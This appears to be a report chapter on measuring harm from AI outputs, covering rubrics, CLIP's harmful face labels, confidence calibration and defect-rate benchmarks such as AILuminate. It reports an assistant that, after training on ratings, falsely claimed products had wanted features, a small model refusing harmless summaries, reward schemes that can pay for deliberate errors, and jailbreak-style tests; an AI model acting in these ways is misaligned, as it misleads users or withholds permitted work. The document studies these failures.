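Measuring accuracy requires a reference answer, which open-ended outputs often don't have. Wang and colleagues used captions written by people as their reference, but they acknowledge that there is no "correct" way to caption an image, because someone has to decide what is worth mentioning. Advice is even harder to write a reference for, since the best answer depends on the reader's circumstances. Li and colleagues point out that on matters of opinion, people with different experiences and beliefs would write different references.

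Graders can instead check key facts, apply a rubric, or ask people which answer they prefer.

SPICE, for example, scores image captions by checking key facts. It breaks a caption into objects, attributes and relationships, and compares them with those in captions written by people. "A tall man holding a red umbrella" becomes a man, an umbrella, "tall", "red" and "holding". This lets a grader accept many wordings, but it leaves out tone and emphasis. A list of facts also catches an omission only if the missing fact is on the list, so the sentence about the fund passes unless somebody listed the risk.

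A rubric lists what a good answer should contain and avoid. To build their medical benchmark, Wu and colleagues had eight language models suggest 17,278 possible actions. A physician, helped by two of the same models, merged these into the final 4,249. The rubric covers only medical harm to the patient, so advice that bankrupts a family can still score well. The automated grader also often marked an action as missing when an answer implied it without stating it.

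The contents of a rubric affect which failures seem most common. In the first version of the benchmark, 76.6% of severe errors were omissions, but much of that figure comes from how many important actions the rubric contains. Omissions would have made up 63.9% of severe errors for a system that chose actions at random, so the 76.6% is weak evidence that models are far too reluctant to recommend actions.

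*IatroBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, scores harm from what an answer leaves out separately from harm from what it says. The six models it tested averaged between 0.79 and 2.28 for omissions, while none averaged above 0.61 for harmful statements. A grader who checked only whether each sentence was true would have missed most of this harm. The comparison between models is less reliable, because the judge, Anthropic's model Opus, also had the best omission score.

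Preference votes don't require a list of facts or a rubric. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes them as well suited to helpfulness, which is often subjective. It treats harmlessness separately, with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and human review of difficult cases.

In the shopping experiment, more than 80% of the assistant's replies got the top satisfaction rating after training on human feedback, a 48% increase. The assistant also became much more likely to claim that a product had the feature a shopper wanted. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9% of replies, and when it had no information, from 20.9% to 84.5%. Users can rate only what they see, so someone who sees only a price and a friendly answer cannot mark the answer down for a missing feature. Their ratings also don't reflect harm to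 anyone else, such as the woman whose address a chatbot gives away.

### Harmful labels from image-text models

Image-text models provided some early evidence that a model can do well on standard tests and still produce harmful outputs. CLIP, one such model, classifies an image by picking the closest label from a list. The user writes the list, so their choices affect which harms are possible.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this by having CLIP classify 10,000 photographs of faces using 21 labels. Fourteen labels combined a race and a gender, four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"), and three concerned crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). The group most affected depended on the type of harm. CLIP gave a non-human label to about 14% of Black faces, compared with 4.9% of all faces. It gave crime labels most often to White and Indian faces, at about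 25% and 24%, compared with 16% for Black faces.

Children were especially likely to get a crime-related or non-human label, so the researchers added the label "child" and ran the test again:

| Age | Harmful label, original list | Harmful label, with "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |

With the same model and photographs, adding one word to the list of possible labels removed most of the harmful labels given to young children. An accuracy score measured with one list may therefore be a poor guide to harm with another.

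The labels also depended on the threshold for showing them. For photographs of members of Congress, the top labels for both sexes at a threshold of 4% included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. Agarwal and colleagues describe these tests as preliminary. Few users would include "gorilla" in a list of labels for people. They conclude that calling a model "better" just because it scores higher on a capability test is inaccurate and potentially dangerous.

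In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested how models label videos of more than 5,500 people, using a standard list of 1,000 labels plus "people" and "face". They counted a result as harmful if most of a model's top five labels were primates, pigs or cockroaches. On average across three sizes of CLIP and a newer model, BLIP-2, results were harmful for 72.9% of people with the darkest skin and 21.6% of people with the lightest. For BLIP-2 alone, the figures were 44.5% and 6.7%. The paper reports a disparity of four to seven times, rounding up ratios of 3.4 and 6.6.

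BLIP-2 does better than CLIP on standard tasks, scoring 94.9% to CLIP's 88% on one test of matching images with text. Hazirbas and colleagues conclude that progress on such tasks does not fix the disparity in harmful labels between skin tones. That is right about the ratio of the rates for the darkest and lightest skin, but BLIP-2 gave people with the darkest skin harmful labels less often than the average model did. The ratio grew because the rate for people with the lightest skin fell by a larger proportion.

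The newer model also distributed the harmful labels differently between women and men. One version of CLIP gave them to 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men, while BLIP-2 gave them to 33.6% of women and 45.7% of men. The study compared only two families of models, which differ in many ways, so it can't show how accuracy in general affects harm.

Its results on confidence suggest that reviewing only doubtful outputs can miss harmful labels. Larger versions of CLIP did not consistently produce harmful labels more often than smaller ones, but they assigned those labels higher confidence. Sending low-confidence labels to a person for review would therefore catch fewer of the larger models' harmful labels. It would work better for BLIP-2, whose harmful labels had low confidence.

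Calling a person a gorilla is also an error, so a perfectly accurate model would never do it. These two studies cast doubt on the scores developers usually report, which come from tests with few or no such errors.

Later work has mostly examined the associations inside the models. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found gender and racial stereotypes in all four versions of CLIP that it audited. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested 131 CLIP models. They measured whether a model's vectors for one group lie closer to pleasant words and images than its vectors for another group do, and compared the results with scores on 35 standard tasks. Models that performed better often had stronger bias, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

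This is less of a problem for accuracy than it sounds. The correlation of 0.78 was for musical instruments being more pleasant than weapons, and the correlation for flowers being more pleasant than insects was 0.56. Neither association harms anyone. For gender, better models associated men more strongly with pleasant things, the opposite of the usual human association. The study also measured distances between vectors, not the labels people would receive.

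Training data may explain why better scores have not removed the bias. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a huge public collection of images and captions. They found that it disproportionately links men, and people who appear Black or Middle Eastern, with crime. They could predict 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion from how often words and groups appear together in the data. A model that learns such data more thoroughly may name objects more accurately but also absorb more of the stereotypes.

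### The argument against regulating for accuracy

People usually say that a model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. Li and colleagues argue that European regulators treat hallucination as an accuracy problem and so miss other ways in which outputs do harm. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Regulators rely on accuracy as a main safeguard against hallucination.
2. Many outputs are "not inaccurate" but can still steer people through emphasis, omission or tone.
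3. As models become more accurate, people check them less, so the remaining errors and slants have more influence.

Therefore rules centred on accuracy leave serious harms untouched and may make some of them worse. Li and colleagues call this the accuracy paradox.

In one example, a user was chatting about sushi when ChatGPT reportedly recommended a nutrition programme, with a working link. Even when the name, price and link in such a recommendation are correct, the user may not realise that the conversation has turned into an advertisement.

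EU law has similar gaps. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy only from systems it classes as high-risk, which leaves out many chatbots that answer health questions. Its ban on manipulation applies only where the harm is significant. European data protection law gives people a right to have false information about themselves corrected. That could help the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as having murdered his children, but it does little for someone whom a model describes in true but slanted terms.

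The second premise is well supported, as paltering shows. The third is plausible but less well supported, because much of the evidence that Li and colleagues cite concerns persuasion or flattery. In one study they describe, GPT-4 tailored its arguments to its opponents and was more persuasive than humans in 64.4% of cases, but this does not show that greater accuracy made it persuasive. They also define hallucination to include flattery and oversimplification, so it is partly true by definition that accuracy cannot cure it.

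Li and colleagues themselves list rules on manipulation, a right to have personal data erased, and a duty on very large platforms to reduce risks to fundamental rights, so the first premise is too strong if it means that regulators have nothing else. They argue more convincingly that these rules have high thresholds and were mostly written for other kinds of system. They ask for measures in addition to improving accuracy, such as models that express uncertainty and present more than one view.

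### Where fewer errors do mean fewer injuries

In some uses, most of the serious harm probably comes from errors. A patient who takes a wrong dose may be injured, and a client who relies on a wrong filing deadline may lose a case they would have won. A model that gets more doses and deadlines right will hurt fewer of these people, unless people become much more careless as the model improves.

The first version of the benchmark by Wu and colleagues tested how closely ordinary scores follow medical harm. It compared the models' safety scores, which fall as an answer's potential for harm rises, with their results on other tests:

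| Test | What it measures | Correlation with medical safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Accuracy on very hard science questions | 0.61 |
| LMArena | People's votes between two models' answers | 0.64 |
| MedQA | Accuracy on medical exam questions | Not significant |

Wu and colleagues call these correlations only moderate. Squaring 0.61 gives 0.37, so the science scores account for about 37% of the variation in safety. The scores would still be useful to a hospital that had no better measure. MedQA probably shows no correlation because most models now score so high on it that it barely separates them. Preference votes correlated with safety about as strongly as science scores did, so they carry some information about harm even though voters miss some problems.

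Accuracy also becomes a better guide to harm when graders count a missing warning or test as an error. But someone first has to find out what people need to be told, as with Irene's deadline.

A system that reduces injuries overall may not reduce them for everyone. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) describe a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but was wrong about 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. They also discuss an AI system that was better overall than six radiologists at finding breast cancer, but missed some cancers that all six had found. A hospital that replaced its radiologists with that system would probably miss fewer cancers, but some of those it missed would be ones that any of the six would have caught. Burnell and colleagues see this as a reason to value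 both AI screening and screening by radiologists.

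## What confidence means for generated text

A hospital would miss fewer cancers if its screening system marked the scans it was most likely to misread so that a radiologist could recheck them. Confidence scores are meant to identify such cases. A classifier computes a score when it picks a label. Generated text can be scored in several ways, and the score may apply to a single word, one claim or the whole answer.

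### Four ways to get a score

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it picked gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

A sequence of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Long answers would always score badly on this measure, so developers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which here is 0.9.

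Both numbers depend on the exact wording. If the benefits chatbot is equally likely to write "The deadline is 31 March" and "Return the form by 31 March", neither sentence can have a probability above 50%, even if the chatbot never gives any other date.

A token score also depends on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five small open models on four sets of questions and scored each answer after different prompts. The same answers scored 0.149 on average after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them.

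The simplest alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This stated confidence usually covers the whole answer, and it works with any chatbot, including those whose makers keep the token probabilities private. But the percentage is itself generated text, and it need not match how often the model is right. When Kim and Kang gave the models answers to rate, the stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

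A third method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten replies give 31 March, that answer scores 0.7. The score measures how consistently the model gives an answer, which may not have much to do with whether the answer is right.

Counting agreement is easy when the answers are dates and harder when they are sentences. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the sampled answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model decides. If P(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*, then

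semantic entropy = −Σ P(*c*) × ln P(*c*)

Suppose the chatbot gives the deadline as 31 March in seven of its ten replies, as thirty days from the letter's arrival in two, and says there is no deadline in one. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten replies had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings, so a higher number means lower confidence.

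A paragraph contains many claims, and replies can agree on some and differ on others. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues had a model split the text into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then had the original model answer each question three more times, and scored each claim by the average entropy across its questions.

| Method | What the number is about | What it requires |
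|---|---|---|
| Token probability | A word, or one exact wording | Access to the model's probabilities |
| Stated percentage | Usually the whole answer | One more line of output |
| Agreement across samples | How often the model repeats an answer | Several replies to each question |
| Semantic entropy | The meaning of a short answer, or of one claim in a long one | Several replies, and a way to compare their meanings |

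Methods that compare samples catch errors that change from one reply to the next, but a model that has learned a common misconception from its training data may repeat it every time and get a perfect score. These methods can also raise false alarms. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the method counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service began.

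### Checking a score against the results

Few scores are perfectly calibrated, and researchers mostly use two measures of how far the share of right answers differs from the confidence.

Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bins with more answers. With *N* answers in total and *n* in a bin,

expected calibration error = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |average confidence in the bin − share right in the bin|

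The Brier score needs no bins. If *p* is the confidence in an answer, and *y* is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong,

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Zero is the best possible result on both. Suppose the chatbot answers ten questions as follows:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 40% |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. For the Brier score, the four right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.81. The two right answers at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones contribute 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, which divided by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.225.

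Now suppose the chatbot attaches 0.6 to all ten answers. Six of the ten are right, so its calibration error falls to zero, but the score no longer helps anyone decide which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same example to distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones.

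The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A useless score, such as the constant 0.6, gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. In the table, there are 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher score in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71.

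By this measure, semantic entropy works fairly well. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version based only on wording. Those models are now old, but Yona and colleagues put most published results for realistic factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85.

### How well calibrated recent models are

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a percentage with each answer. Some questions were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access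 and a minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

The paper stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration diverge, because that model tied for the best Brier score to three decimal places, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The five models that scored worse than a random guesser are stronger evidence, because several of them were reasonably accurate.

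Other tests have found large gaps between strong models' stated confidence and their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its answers had a stated confidence of 90% or more, so a rule that sent only answers below 90% to a person would have missed most of its errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but mildly overconfident when the evidence it needed was buried.

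A model's stated confidence may be least accurate on the hardest problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its chance on each. On the 87 valid problems that were still open, the average stated chance was 61.7%, but the model settled nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had stated 50% for every problem.

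The model probably looked more overconfident than it would have on a random list because of how it chose the problems. If its estimates contain errors in both directions, a list of problems with high estimates will include many that it overrated. The ranking was still useful. Of the 17 problems with a stated chance of 75% or more, the model solved four, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician could use such scores to choose where to start, but shouldn't rely on the percentages when planning.

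### Training a model to give better scores

Part of the problem may come from how developers train models. Models first learn to predict text, and this stage rewards them for assigning accurate probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues from theory that this should often produce calibration over meanings as well as words. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration to last through later reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. It also predicts that step-by-step reasoning can break calibration.

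The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains, this encourages guessing, because a wrong guess costs no more than an admission of ignorance. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) instead has the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtracts a Brier penalty:

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

A right answer given with a confidence of 1 receives a reward of 1. A wrong answer receives a reward of −0.81 if the confidence was 0.9, and 0 if the confidence was 0. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right.

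If the model gives an honest confidence score, its average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², where *p* is the chance that its answer is right. This rises with *p*, so the model does best by also giving the answer most likely to be right. Deliberately wrong answers with a confidence of zero are perfectly calibrated, but their reward is zero.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a logarithmic penalty, another common way to encourage honest probabilities, has no upper limit and could reward deliberate errors. With natural logarithms, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0.

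*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the model's confidence in its reasoning. All these rewards can be computed only when someone knows whether an answer is right. They can therefore train a model to score its answers about deadlines, but not directly its answers about whether Irene should appeal.

### One threshold and eight set-ups

Suppose a government department requires a person to check every output with a score below 0.99. In *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services*, Yorke (2026) tested how much such a rule depends on how the department sets up its model.

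Yorke used GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already sorted the same questions. Yorke ran the model in eight configurations. Some included example answers in the prompt, some asked for reasoning before the label, and one specified the historical period. An office might reasonably choose any of them.

Accuracy hardly changed across configurations, ranging from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet the label depended on the configuration for 24.3% of the questions. For example, one MP described a refuge in financial crisis and asked for help for women facing violence. Five configurations labeled the question law and crime, as the human coders had, and three labeled it social welfare. In three configurations, international affairs replaced government operations as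 the most common topic, so a report on what Parliament cares about could change with the wording of a prompt.

The share of outputs that the rule sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Yorke gives the accuracy of the remaining outputs for two of the configurations:

| Configuration | Sent for review | Accuracy, all outputs | Accuracy, outputs not sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
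| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

The rule was useful with the default prompt, though about one in six of the labels that passed it still differed from the human coders' labels. With step-by-step reasoning, the rule had almost no effect because nearly every score was close to 1.

The 0.99 came from taking the highest probability among the valid topic codes at one chosen token, and it was not a calibrated probability of being right. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, that token could come before the final label. The score may then have described something other than the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. The experiment still shows that a department could adopt a sensible-sounding threshold and end up reviewing almost nothing.

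Agreement among configurations was also an imperfect guide. All eight gave the same label to 908 questions, but that label differed from the human one for 191 of them (21.0%). The human coders may have been wrong in some cases, since many questions touch on several topics.

Yorke ran the default configuration five more times without changing anything, and even then 5.4% of questions changed label at least once. Those runs came five months after the main experiment, so some of the differences between configurations may be due to changes in the model. The study covers one task and one ageing model, and it didn't observe reviewers or measure harm.

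Yorke also read 37 policy documents, 19 from the UK and 18 from the EU, to see whether they would catch such problems. Both sets say organisations should test AI outputs and have people oversee them, but mostly let organisations choose the measures and thresholds. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to set suitable metrics and thresholds in advance, but does not specify which ones. One UK framework suggests, as an illustration, that reviewers should find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. UK guidance also recommends running the same prompt several times, but the passages Yorke cites do not set a common measure of how closely the answers agree.

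The UK documents mostly call for public bodies to check their own use of AI, while the EU places heavy testing duties on suppliers. Neither consistently calls for a report of how many labels change between set-ups or how a review rule picks its outputs. Yorke recommends a short record that covers both, along with the intended use and why errors would matter. The effort seems small compared with the risk of relying on a review rule that checks 0.9% of outputs.

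### Confident errors on a phone

A department can at least hire reviewers, but many phone apps pass a model's answer straight to the user. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the small on-device language model that Apple lets other developers build into their apps.

On factual questions, the model's average stated confidence was 98.8%, and it was barely lower when the answer was wrong. The calibration error was 70 percentage points, and the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. About 68% of its answers were wrong but had a stated confidence of at least 80%. The grader accepted only answers that matched the reference after minor tidying, so it may have marked some correct answers wrong, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

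The model also confidently made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about a property of something that doesn't exist. Three other small models did so for between 7% and 26%. Yet the first model refused to summarise 18% of a set of harmless texts, while the others refused none. The summaries it did produce were more faithful to the source texts than those of the other three.

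Pandey and colleagues then asked whether a user could spot the confident errors. They measured 15 visible features, such as length, readability and hedging, in 3,019 confident answers and trained a classifier to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The features did not cover meaning, so someone who knows the subject could still notice a mistake, but people often ask a question because they don't know the subject.

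Checking for agreement worked much better. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and withheld the answer when the samples disagreed too much. On a smaller set of false-premise questions, confidently invented answers fell from 75% to 3%. On factual questions, accuracy among the answers given rose from 43% to 83%, but the model answered only 28% of the questions. Sampling five times uses more battery power and can slow the reply.

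The audit treats a confident error as the harmful event, but in the terms used earlier it is a hazard, because the researchers did not study users or what users did with the answers. The other small models' stated confidence was also close to useless, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, so the problem is not limited to Apple.

### What readers infer from the wording

Most people who use a chatbot never see a score. They judge how far to trust an answer from how it reads.

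In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and computed each model's confidence from its token probabilities.

The models' scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' AUROC was about 0.60, and on the multiple-choice questions they were generally too confident in the model. The probabilities contained useful information that the participants did not get from the text.

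A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then simulated a system whose wording matched the model's confidence by keeping only the responses where it already did. People's estimates became better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases, and most lacked the knowledge to find a better one. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the reader can act on that doubt, for example by phoning the benefits office.

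Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, let people check. They gave 192 US adults eight hard medical questions each, with links and a search engine to hand. The model's answer was wrong for half of the questions. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw it as a single score for the answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words:

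| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Clicked a link | Own answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 55.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | No significant change | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made them check less, perhaps because a neat diagram of the reasoning felt like a check. The three displays used different methods to compute and show uncertainty, so the experiment can't show whether the level of detail caused these effects. The results still suggest that adding a score can make people less careful.

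Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) describes a study in which intelligence analysts interpreted expressions of uncertainty inconsistently, whether in words or in pictures.

Hedges help only if models use them where they matter. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research on how models describe risk, including a finding that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario is more severe or the user sounds anxious. If that holds in ordinary use, people with a lot at stake get less information about how far to trust the answer.

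### What a perfect score would leave out

There are still good reasons to use confidence scores. Asking a model for a percentage costs almost nothing, and even five samples cost far less than a doctor's opinion. Unlike average accuracy, a confidence score applies to a single output, so a system can use it to withhold a doubtful answer before anyone acts on it.

A model that withholds doubtful answers will also withhold some right ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose scores have an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%. They would rather have the model give its doubtful answers with an honest hedge, so that "I am uncertain" means it would probably answer differently if asked again. This keeps the useful answers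 but relies on readers to respond well to hedges, and the experiments above give only modest evidence that they will.

Choosing when to withhold an answer also requires information that the score does not contain. Suppose a right answer is worth *B* to the reader, a wrong one costs *L*, and silence does neither good nor harm. If *p* is the calibrated chance of being right, answering is better on average when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, which means

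*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*)

If the right closing time saves a claimant $5 and the wrong one costs $5, the chatbot should answer whenever its confidence is above 50%. If the right deadline saves $20 and the wrong one costs $800, it should answer only above 97.6%. Confidence of 94% is therefore enough to give the closing time but not the deadline. Someone has to find out the benefit of a right answer (*B*) and the loss from a wrong one (*L*), which differ from one claimant to the next.

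Some harms are too gradual for a rule like this to catch. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, use the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident answers with small inaccuracies, oversimplifications or biases. They argue that careless speech mainly damages shared knowledge, and that the damage builds up over many outputs. The loss from any one answer might be close to zero, so nearly all such answers would pass the rule.

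The formula also assumes that correct answers do good, but the correct answer Irene received did not. The chatbot would still have sent it to her if its confidence score had been perfectly calibrated at 100%.

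## Counting outputs judged harmful

The defect rate measures harm more directly. It is the share of a model's outputs on a test set that a grader, either a person or another model, marks as harmful. It is the most common harm measure, and unlike accuracy, it can cover threats, insults and other outputs that are neither right nor wrong.

### How to produce a defect rate

Magooda, Helyar and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms*, described how Microsoft automated the count. A test for violent content might go like this:

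1. Experts write guidelines that define violent content, give examples and set out a severity scale from 1 to 10.
2. They also write templates for conversations, with blanks for details such as the topic.
3. A language model plays the user, following a completed template, and talks to the model under test.
4. A language model reads each conversation and scores its severity according to the guidelines.
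5. A program works out the share of conversations that score at or above a cut-off, such as 7.

In other words,

defect rate = conversations at or above the cut-off / all conversations

Suppose the cut-off is 7 and 30 of 1,000 conversations score 7 or more, so the defect rate is 3%. If another 50 score 5 or 6, lowering the cut-off to 5 raises the rate to 8%, even though the conversations are the same. Magooda and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off depends partly on the policies of whoever builds the system.

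They tried the method on three unnamed models, with GPT-4 as both the user and the grader:

| Defect | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Violent content | 17.7% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| Hateful or unfair content | 14.9% | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| Protected song lyrics | 45.8% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Protected text from books | 2.8% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Protected text from news | 9.6% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

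The templates steer conversations towards the harm, so the 17.7% does not estimate how often ordinary conversations with Model 1 turn violent. Magooda and colleagues stress that all such rates are relative. A rate of 0% means only that the system failed none of the tests in that set.

They suggest that Models 2 and 3 may be better for real products, partly because they leak less protected material. That is true of songs and news, but Model 1 leaked text from books half as often. The differences in harmful content are also small. If each figure came from 1,000 conversations, chance could easily explain the gap between 14.9% and 13.2%.

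To check the grader, the researchers compared GPT-4's scores with people's on 266 answers, each rated from 1 to 5 for how well it stuck to a text the model had been given. GPT-4 and the people gave the same score 60% of the time, and their scores were within one point 80.5% of the time and within two points 93.6% of the time. The last figure is very weak evidence of agreement, since a grader that gave every answer a 3 would have scored 100%. GPT-4 also sometimes gave the same sample different scores, so the researchers repeat the grading, for example five or seven times, and take the majority score.

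### Twelve hazards and five grades

The best-known current benchmark of this kind is AILuminate, from the non-profit MLCommons. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, set out its twelve hazard categories:

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy, intellectual property |
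| Contextual | Sexual content, specialized advice |

The official test has 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each category. Some are written as if by people who ask for harmful material outright, and others as if by people who know a little about AI safety and might, for example, pose as researchers. The system replies once to each prompt, and MLCommons still tests only single exchanges like these in the main benchmark.

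Several language models then grade the replies together, so that no single company's model decides the result. Three human raters labelled each reply in the models' training data, and the majority decided the label. MLCommons keeps the details of the graders secret, because a developer could use them to filter a system's replies and get a perfect score.

The final grade depends mostly on a comparison with a reference system. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring small models whose weights are openly available, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. Then

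relative ratio = system's violation rate / reference violation rate

The English results, from MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, cover 15 systems:

| Grade | Requirement | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of 0.1% or less | None |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9b, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | Eight systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
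| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to 3 | Mistral Large and Ministral 8B, without output moderation |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | OLMo 7b |

Both Mistral models rose to Good when a moderation filter checked their outputs, so the grade describes the whole system, not just the model. An unchanged system's grade can also fall if small open models improve, because the reference violation rate then drops and every other system's ratio to it rises.

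These models are from 2024, so their grades are weak evidence about the ones people use now. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarises grades for much the same set and adds Phi 4, which got Very Good. It also covers a draft version of AILuminate in which testers try to trick systems into breaking their rules. Nearly every system's score fell under attack, some by a full grade or more.

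On another set of tests, HELM Safety, most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98. Stanford HAI suggests that such tests may no longer be detailed enough to tell the leading models apart.

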